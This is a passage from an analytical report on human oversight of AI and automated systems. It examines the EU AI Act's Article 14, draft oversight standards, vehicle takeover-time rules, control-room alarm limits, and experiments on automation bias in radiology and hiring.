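The draft standard then divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Prior approval, the arrangement in the benefits office, has no heading of its own, although the text may still cover it. The closest heading is in the clause on biometric identification and concerns preventing the system from releasing unreviewed matches.

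After the measures left to deployers, the draft covers automation bias, the interpretation of outputs, training material, and the four ways the overseer, whom it calls the "designated person", can intervene. The two headings on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing for it, together take up less than a page.

### An illustration: screening job applicants

The following invented example shows what a provider might have to consider under each heading. The clauses themselves may require something different.

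Suppose a provider sells a system that scores job applications, and an employer uses it to fill 40 posts. The system marks 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants for rejection, and a recruiter is the person designated to oversee it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an employer that builds its own AI agent to sift CVs, perhaps from a general-purpose chatbot, can become the provider and take on the provider's duties too.

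**Risk scenarios.** CEN-CENELEC's companion draft on logging defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person affected never notices it. If a hiring system has learned to count employment gaps against applicants, that learned pattern is the hazard. A mother returning to work after three years at home is exposed to it when she applies, and the harm is a discriminatory rejection whose cause she will probably never discover.

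**Reaction timeframe.** If the system emails rejections as soon as it has scored the applications, the recruiter has no time to stop a wrong one. Holding the emails for five working days would give her that time. The provider can easily build in this delay, and it may help applicants more than a long training course for the recruiter would. A system that has to act within milliseconds cannot allow such a delay, and the draft has a separate heading for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

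**Overload and conflict.** Reading 1,400 rejected applications at two minutes each takes 46 hours and 40 minutes. If the recruiter has ten hours, she can read 300, so the provider has to decide which 300 she should see or state that the employer needs more recruiters. "Conflict" could mean several things, but one that would matter here is a bonus that depends on the recruiter filling the posts quickly.

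In a retrospective review, the recruiter could check a random sample of 100 rejections, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Suppose the problem with employment gaps has led to 28 wrong rejections, or 2% of all rejections. The sample would contain two of them on average, with roughly a one-in-eight chance of containing none. Even if she caught every error in the sample, she would therefore directly help very few applicants. The review would help the others only if she recognised the pattern and searched for similar cases.

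**Alert-triggered intervention.** The system could instead flag every rejected applicant with a gap of more than a year. If there are 250, the recruiter can review them all in 8 hours and 20 minutes. This would probably work much better than a random sample, but only because the provider already suspected a problem with gaps. If the system also misreads foreign diplomas and nobody has thought of that, it won't raise an alert, so an employer would probably want to combine alerts with a small random sample.

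Someone could continuously monitor the rejection rates for different groups as applications arrive. This makes more sense for a recruitment platform that handles thousands of applications a day than for recruitment to 40 posts. It also brings back the vigilance decrement, since the figures will look normal nearly all the time.

Some measures fall to the deployer, in this case the employer. The provider cannot control how many hours the employer gives the recruiter, but it can write in the instructions that each flagged application needs two minutes and that the employer must not send rejections until the review is finished. The draft has a heading on limits to residual risk, the risk that remains after all the controls. Without such limits, a provider might sell a badly biased system and declare that recruiters will correct its mistakes.

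The recruiter also needs tools to intervene:

| Intervention | What the recruiter does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores the score and judges the application herself | She has already seen the score, and it influences her |
| Override | Changes "reject" to "invite" | The software asks her to justify changes but not agreements |
| Reverse | Withdraws a rejection that has already gone out | The employer has filled the post |
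| Safe state | Stops all automatic rejections and puts the applications in a queue | The queue is still there when the employer makes its offers |

A safe state is harder to define for a hiring system than for a machine. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but stopping a hiring system can leave the last 500 applications unread. The employer might also have to delay its offers to make the stopped state safe.

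### Awareness of automation bias

The recruiter could have all these tools and still accept nearly every score. Article 14 addresses this risk only by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this mandates awareness without regulating the bias itself. A provider might display a permanent warning that people tend to trust computers too much, and the recruiter might read it without checking the scores any more carefully.

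They also argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, which falls only on the provider, is on the wrong party or should at least cover the deployer too. Psychological research links automation bias to system design and also to individual, motivational and organisational factors, many of which the deployer controls. An employer who allowed a recruiter ten seconds per application would undo much of the benefit of a screen the provider had designed well.

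Enforcement is another problem. To prove that the recruiter relied too heavily on the system, an authority would need to know the right decision, but in hiring, nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this difficulty in many kinds of oversight decision.

The European Parliament originally wanted more than the final Act requires. In an opinion, it called for safe design and for oversight based on appropriate training, to "overcome" automation bias. It also referred to experiments in which people gave machines more autonomy than the designers intended. The final Act keeps the term "automation bias" but drops most of this explanation. Readers can easily attribute the Parliament's stronger aim to the final text. VDE, for example, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure.

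A duty to eliminate automation bias would be impossible to fulfil, because no provider can guarantee that a person will be free of a psychological tendency. The Act's awareness requirement at least gives an inspector something to look for, such as a chapter in the training material. Article 14 also requires oversight as a whole to be effective. A provider whose own trials showed recruiters accepting almost every wrong score could hardly claim that a warning on the screen met that requirement.

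This answers only part of the objection, because the law could have required more than awareness without requiring a guarantee. It could have required providers to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs, or to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion. The standard may fill some of this gap. Part 3, which did not exist when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote, has a heading on testing for automation bias, which suggests that the drafters want more than awareness. How much more depends on whether the clause requires or only recommends the test, and on what has to happen when overseers do badly.

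Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and human-AI interaction. This could stop providers from relying on measures that researchers have found useless. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with the rule that requirements must be objectively verifiable, because psychologists disagree and an inspector can't be expected to settle their disputes. Still, CEN-CENELEC already expect providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they manage risks, so a similar reference for oversight would not be a radical step.

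### Who should decide questions about rights

If the screening system rejects 75% of female applicants and 65% of similarly qualified male applicants, somebody has to decide whether the difference is large enough that the recruiter must intervene. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment by AI systems are unacceptable. They doubt that harmonised standards will resolve every such question.

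Critics think standards committees are the wrong place to try. According to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, company representatives fill most of the seats because few public-interest groups can spare the time and expertise. WITNESS has taken part in JTC 21 through the British standards body since March 2026, so it knows the process firsthand, but it would also benefit from more support for groups like itself. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has taken up a related concern. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the process more open.

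The committee seems to leave many of these questions to providers. Under the draft on risk management, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but CEN-CENELEC do not specify acceptable levels. An informative annex, which contains no requirements, discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The company that sells the screening system would therefore decide how large a risk of discrimination is acceptable, at least until an authority or a court disagreed. This is arguably worse than leaving the decision to a committee, which has to make its draft public and win a vote, and whose members don't all profit from the same product.

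A difference in rejection rates can mean something quite different for nurses than for pilots, and the provider knows the system best. These are sensible reasons to set different thresholds for different sectors instead of a single level, but they do not explain why the provider, which sells the system, should choose them.

Defenders of the system can reply that standards bodies don't have final authority. Elected legislators wrote Article 14, companies are free to comply without the standard, and the Commission decides whether to cite it. National bodies also use their votes, as the failure of prEN 18286 showed. adamleonsmith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 that can comment on drafts, although the countries vote on them. The process is formally quite open, but a right to comment does little for groups that lack the staff to read a technical draft. BSI invited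 the public to read Part 3 and comment on its website. The page recorded four comments, although other people may have commented by email or in other countries.

The pressure to finish makes this harder. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the measures of October 2025 included small drafting groups of already active experts to complete the standards. This is a reasonable way to write a text quickly, but it is likely to keep out anyone who has just arrived.

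In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standardisation system (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). Standards bodies would have stronger obligations to include civil society, academia, public authorities and small firms, and everyone would have free access to standards developed under EU law. The Commission also wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, which would give newcomers less time to catch up. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and JTC 21 will probably finish Part 3 before they adopt it.

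## Standards that set numbers: driver takeover time and control-room alarm rates

The public descriptions of the AI standards covered so far do not specify a level of human performance, but two other fields have set numbers for an operator's task. International vehicle rules specify how long a self-steering car must wait for its driver to take over, and industrial alarm standards specify how many alarms an operator should receive in ten minutes. These rules and standards are the closest existing models for the European draft's clauses on reaction time and overload.

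### How a car hands control back

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car within its lane for long periods without driver input. Carmakers must show a testing body, called a technical service, that their system meets the regulation. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

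The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

While the system is active, it drives the car and must handle every situation, including its own failures. The driver does not have to watch the road and, where national traffic law allows, may watch a film on the car's built-in screen. But the driver has to remain available, and the car has to check this continuously.

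If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover demand, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The car must also check for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, or use of the driver's controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover demand.

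The car also issues a demand when it approaches the end of the motorway, meets roadworks or bad weather it cannot handle, or detects a fault. The sequence is then as follows:

| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other entertainment on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel |
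| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to bring itself to a stop if the driver has not taken over |

The last step is the "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane, and stays there until the driver moves it.

In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 35 metres to stop from the lower speed and 163 metres from the higher one. If the driver never responds and the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds before braking, it therefore travels about 200 metres in total from 60 km/h and about 520 metres from 130 km/h.

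For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. A car travelling at a steady 130 km/h would therefore have to issue the demand at least half a kilometre before the exit.

For an event it could not foresee, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than half a kilometre away. The car must keep driving throughout the ten seconds. If it comes up behind a stationary vehicle in that time, it must stop by itself, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary.

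The ten-second requirement therefore applies to the car. A technical service can test it with a stopwatch, without knowing anything about the driver. The regulation does not require any particular share of drivers to take over in time or to drive well afterwards.

This arrangement has a gap for severe failures, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure or a brake fault. The car may then begin stopping immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. It must still try to hand over control safely, but a driver absorbed in a film may have very little time to understand what has gone wrong.

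### Available, attentive and aware

The regulation distinguishes between a driver who is available and one who is attentive. A driver watching a film counts as available because they still blink and move. To count as attentive, the driver must be looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or moving their head in a way that fits the driving task. The car checks for attentiveness when the driver takes over, and the result affects how much force the driver must apply to the steering wheel to override the system.

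Neither test measures situation awareness. A driver can look at the road for two seconds without noticing the lorry in the next lane. The drafters probably settled for gaze because a camera can record where the eyes point but not what the driver has understood.

The time limits can also add up. If a driver falls asleep just after giving the last signs of being awake, up to 30 seconds can pass before the warning, another 15 before the takeover demand and at least 10 more before the car begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels almost two kilometres. A good system would detect closed eyes much sooner, and the regulation allows, but doesn't require, it to react earlier.

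### How long drivers take

Many studies have measured takeover time, mostly by interrupting drivers in a simulator and recording how long they need to act on the controls. The average is typically a few seconds. The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), is a meta-analysis of 129 studies.

Average takeover times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when the driver had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were longer when the driver was holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

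They also found a close relationship between the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual times are spread. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also widen the range of times, which greatly increases the number of drivers who miss a fixed deadline. In an invented example, takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for reaction times with a long tail of slow responses. About 3 drivers in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds. If using a phone raised the mean to 5 seconds and the standard deviation to 2.5, about 44 in 1,000 would, roughly sixteen times as many.

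The meta-analysis uses the average from each study, so it provides little information about the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in their slides on the results, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual participants could have taken much longer and that the drivers who crash are outliers. They also noted that the meta-analysis covers the time taken and not the quality of the driving that follows. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane would therefore still have a short takeover time.

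These times also may not show how quickly drivers can take over. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent, so some of the slow ones may have seen no reason to hurry. Someone who sees a clear road, finishes a text message and takes the wheel after eight seconds might have been able to do it sooner. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the ability to take over from the motivation to do so.

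The evidence supports some parts of Regulation 157 better than others. The requirements to include a sound or vibration in the takeover demand and to suspend the built-in screens both fit the results well. However, the car cannot stop drivers from using handheld phones, which also slow their responses. Practice seems to help too, but a rule on approving vehicles is poorly suited to making drivers practise. Licensing law or a compulsory demonstration when the customer collects the car would be more suitable.

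The regulation does not explain where the ten seconds came from. Ten seconds is longer than typical average takeover times, which suggests that it is at least compatible with the experiments. But experiments alone could not settle the number, because someone has to weigh two risks. If the car waits longer, fewer drivers will end up stationary in a motorway lane because they were a little slow to respond, but the car will also drive for longer after its system has detected that it needs a human. Since ten is a round number, it was probably negotiated.

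### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to monitor it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

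The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other", and it could not predict her path because it did not account for people crossing the road outside a crossing. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Even a driver who had been watching the road would have struggled to do much with a warning that late.

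The NTSB reports that the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. She was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

Uber had made her task harder. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had stopped putting two people in each test car less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, according to METRO Magazine. The NTSB found that the unit's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to the crash.

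In Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, the operator had causal power because the steering wheel and brake pedal worked, but she lacked support for staying attentive. She was alone at night in a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and that kind of task produces a vigilance decrement. This does not excuse watching a video, but an employer can predict that some operators will eventually look away, and Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed.

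The availability check in Regulation 157 would probably not have helped. A person watching a video blinks and moves her head, so the car would have classed her as available. The regulation can allow this because it requires the car itself to avoid the collisions it can foresee and prevent. Uber's test relied on the operator to catch every mistake, but Uber provided conditions that hardly suited even a driver who is free to watch a film.

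Uber later changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. The company made this claim already knowing the circumstances of the crash, but if it is right, better software would have helped Herzberg far more than a reminder to the operator.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle rules. Under UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognise each other's approvals, while the parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries to put into their own law. China, the EU and the United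 States all voted for the Global Technical Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under the procedure described by the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will apply in the countries that have neither objected to it nor opted out.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a company that sells vehicle security products, describes new rules that require a "fallback user" for some features but not for others. A fallback user must take control when the system requests it. The system must check that this person is ready before it hands over, and if nobody responds, it must bring the car into a safe condition by itself. A driverless taxi has no takeover time to set, because no one on board has to take over.

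The drafters also moved away from fixed limits. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the draft rules rely more on monitoring of cars in use and on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) than on strict tests with pass marks. AUTOCRYPT's summary mentions no fixed takeover period.

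A safety case could work better than a universal ten-second takeover period. A manufacturer might have to justify the period it chose through trials with its own warnings and customers, and a slow lorry might get a different period from a fast car. But a fixed period can be checked cheaply with a stopwatch and the result is hard to dispute, while a safety case of several hundred pages needs an assessor who can find its weak point. Where the manufacturer has more experts than the authority, I expect a fixed period to protect people better.

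Negotiations over the wording of a gaze check included an April 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on whether the user must have looked at "a" or "the" area relevant to driving. The proposal divided that area into zones such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the side windows. Whether a glance at one zone was enough would depend on the type of system and the situation.

Separate UN rules cover driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver remains responsible and must monitor it throughout. The driver's job is closer to the one in Tempe than to the one under Regulation 157. The main safeguard in the latest version of the rules is that the driver stays "visually engaged". The road safety campaign group ETSC objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky “Level 2++” technology in Europe* that eye tracking cannot detect whether a driver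 who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. The motoring federation FIA makes a milder version of the point in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, warning against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise these systems.

### The Milford Haven explosion

Control-room operators have a different problem because they may receive far too many alarms at once. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning. Over the next few hours, liquid built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overwhelmed the system that carries waste gas to the flare, a pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

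The two operators are usually said to have received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split them evenly, each would have had 4.8 seconds to read an alarm, understand it and act on it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concluded that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists several other causes. The screens gave no overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have made the important one easier to notice, but might not have been enough to prevent the explosion.

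IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, drew lessons that include limiting the number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor and documenting the response each one requires. The lessons also include a critical alarm for a high liquid level in the flare system's drum, so the aim of reducing the overall number did not apply to every kind of alarm.

### The alarm-rate limits

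EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, first appeared in 1999, two years after HSE published its full report on Milford Haven. In 2009 the International Society of Automation published the American standard ISA-18.2, which became the basis for the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014. All three documents must be bought, and most people know the limits they set from summaries. The figures here are the ones engineers commonly quote, and anyone putting them into a contract would need to check the current editions.

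In normal operation, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is considered acceptable, and about two is considered the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and a common target is for fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods to be floods. The operators at Milford Haven faced alarms at about 25 times the flood threshold.

A control room can meet the 1% target and still have about seven hours of alarm floods a month, since a 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods and 43 of them could be floods. Averages can mislead even more. A plant with 144 alarms in one ten-minute period and none for the rest of the day would average exactly one alarm per ten minutes. It would also meet the 1% target, since one period in 144 is 0.7%. Only a separate limit on the worst period would rule this out. A study's average takeover time hides the slowest drivers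 in the same way.

These limits seem to be based more on plant surveys and experienced engineers' judgement than on controlled experiments. The same limits apply to refineries and power stations, and to alarms that need one click or half an hour of diagnosis. ISA-18.2 treats its targets as approximate, and it would be hard to show that going from nine alarms in ten minutes to eleven makes a plant dangerous.

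An inexact limit can still be useful. No plausible experiment would show that an operator can properly handle 250 alarms in ten minutes, and a company that records such a number can't excuse it by arguing that the threshold should have been 14. Engineers can also compare the figures from month to month, and the control system's log provides the count with almost no extra work.

The greater danger is that a company lowers its alarm rate without improving the control room. Engineers can cut the rate by fixing faulty sensors and merging alarms that always occur together, or by switching off alarms that annoy people. The monthly report would look the same either way, so an inspector would also need to see which alarms had disappeared and why.

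### Why these fields could set numbers

Drivers and control-room operators have fairly well-defined tasks. A driver who receives a takeover demand has to take the wheel, and a plant can write down in advance what an operator should do about a high liquid level. But the benefits clerk from the earlier examples has to decide whether each recommendation is right, and nobody can list the correct responses beforehand.

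Both fields also have events that a machine can time and count. The standards mostly measure the load that the machine places on the person rather than how well the person copes. Regulation 157 sets how long the car must wait for the driver, and the alarm standards set how often the system may interrupt the operator. Neither sets a hit rate, so these numbers are less ambitious than the planted-error test described earlier, but they are much easier to check.

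A standard for AI oversight could borrow this approach. The clerk with two hundred files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The standard could require the office to run a trial and use it to set a minimum time per file, which an inspector could compare with the system's log. The same kind of limit might suit a person who approves an AI agent's actions. The standard should not copy the alarm figures directly, because an operator deals with alarms on top of other work, while reviewing files is the clerk's whole job.

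The drafters could settle on ten seconds much more easily because the car had a safe state. It stops if the driver doesn't respond, so they could accept that some drivers would be late. The refinery at Milford Haven had a safe state too, but people had to choose it, and they kept the unit running. An automatic fallback is much better than one that depends on the judgement of an overloaded operator. A benefits office could create an automatic fallback by holding every refusal until the clerk has had the minimum time to review it, although the delay would hurt claimants who urgently need money.

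The signal that tells a person to step in is the hardest part of these standards to transfer to other systems. A lane-keeping car must detect when it needs its driver, and an alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a set limit. A benefits system that wrongly recommends a refusal usually doesn't detect the error, so it gives the clerk no reason to look at that file more closely than the others. Uber's car also failed to detect that anything was wrong for more than four of the 5.6 seconds in which it could detect Herzberg.

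## People reviewing AI recommendations in medicine, hiring and public decisions

To test how well professionals catch errors that a system doesn't flag, researchers give them advice already known to be wrong. Many of the clearest experiments come from radiology, where a biopsy or years of follow-up can show whether a patient had cancer. Hiring and benefits offices rarely get such clear evidence of whether a decision was right.

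### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings on breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system that the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

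| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had been practising for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of these cases wrong.

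The radiologists also rejected some correct suggestions. Inexperienced readers gave a wrong rating in about 20% of the cases where the suggestion was right, and a correct one in about 20% of the cases where it was wrong. At those rates, they would each make about 15 errors on the 40 test mammograms, compared with 12 for someone who copied every suggestion. A very experienced reader would make between 11 and 12, so even the best group would barely have improved on a system that was wrong 30% of the time. A more accurate system would have left them fewer errors to correct and more correct suggestions to wrongly reject.

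The experiment's main weakness is that the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the error rate was far higher than in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The results aren't necessarily too pessimistic, though, because people are most likely to stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

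Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 mammography cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often with the AI.

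However, the readers cleared 39% of the 14 cases that the AI wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they worked alone. They would have cleared fewer if they had deferred to the AI. Perhaps the AI made them less inclined to recall anyone, in which case automation bias explains only part of the drop in sensitivity. Ten readers and 14 cases of each kind are too few to tell.

Experience seems to help reviewers resist AI errors, but how much varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment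 is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't influence experts.

It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice but were told it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so the radiologists might not have done much better with a confident colleague in place of the AI.

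The best evidence in favour of AI-assisted reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. According to Sánchez, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the usual group, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, which suggests that radiologists weren't just finding more harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones.

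This result is compatible with the reader experiments, because radiologists can follow some of the AI's mistakes while the AI catches many more of theirs. MASAI measured how well the radiologists and the AI performed together, which is what matters most to the women being screened, but its results don't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors. A clinic whose AI worked less well than the Swedish one would depend heavily on its radiologists catching those errors.

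### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then used the results to train systems that predicted who would do well.

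Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third decided alone. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

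The professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led the professionals to discriminate against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

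None of them followed the systems closely. Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, rather than automation bias. This is hardly better for oversight, because the professionals rejected many recommendations without singling out the discriminatory ones. An office that reports how often its staff override the system, without checking which recommendations they override, could be reporting a similar pattern.

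The experiment was artificial in several ways. Participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant and earned about 4 to 6 euros. They were paid for picking good performers, not for being fair. Most would have earned more by following either system than by using their own judgement, so anyone who corrected the bias might have lost money. But the same conflict exists in real companies. In follow-up sessions with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

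In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, but the participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. A benefits clerk who already suspects applicants from one neighbourhood might approve every refusal the AI recommends there but carefully question the refusals it recommends elsewhere. Each decision could look reasonable on its own, so a supervisor would have to compare the clerk's decisions across neighbourhoods to notice the bias.

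### When a person improves on the AI

Individual experiments can mislead, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

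People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On the measures the researchers used, it would on average have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

Whether people and an AI did better together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one study in the sample, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers had people classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Across all the experiments, the combination outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good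 at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

If that is right, accuracy will become a weaker reason for human oversight as AI systems improve, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone, which is much weaker than current models, scored 92%.

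A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having, for example if they introduce ten trivial errors but prevent a fatal one. The meta-analysis can't show how often this happens, because most of its measures don't distinguish errors by the harm they cause. The experiments also varied greatly, and many used crowdworkers or students on tasks designed for the laboratory.

Results also depended on the type of task. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or image, though this gain could be due to chance. Approving or rejecting a recommendation is a decision, so overseers mostly do the kind of task on which combinations did worse.

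Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone, although only 171 results included the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the numbers may therefore be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes the overall pattern fairly credible.

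### Whether doctors lose skill

Bainbridge argued that operators who stop practising lose the skill they need to take over. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence on whether this happens to doctors who use AI, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). They examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres, which introduced polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

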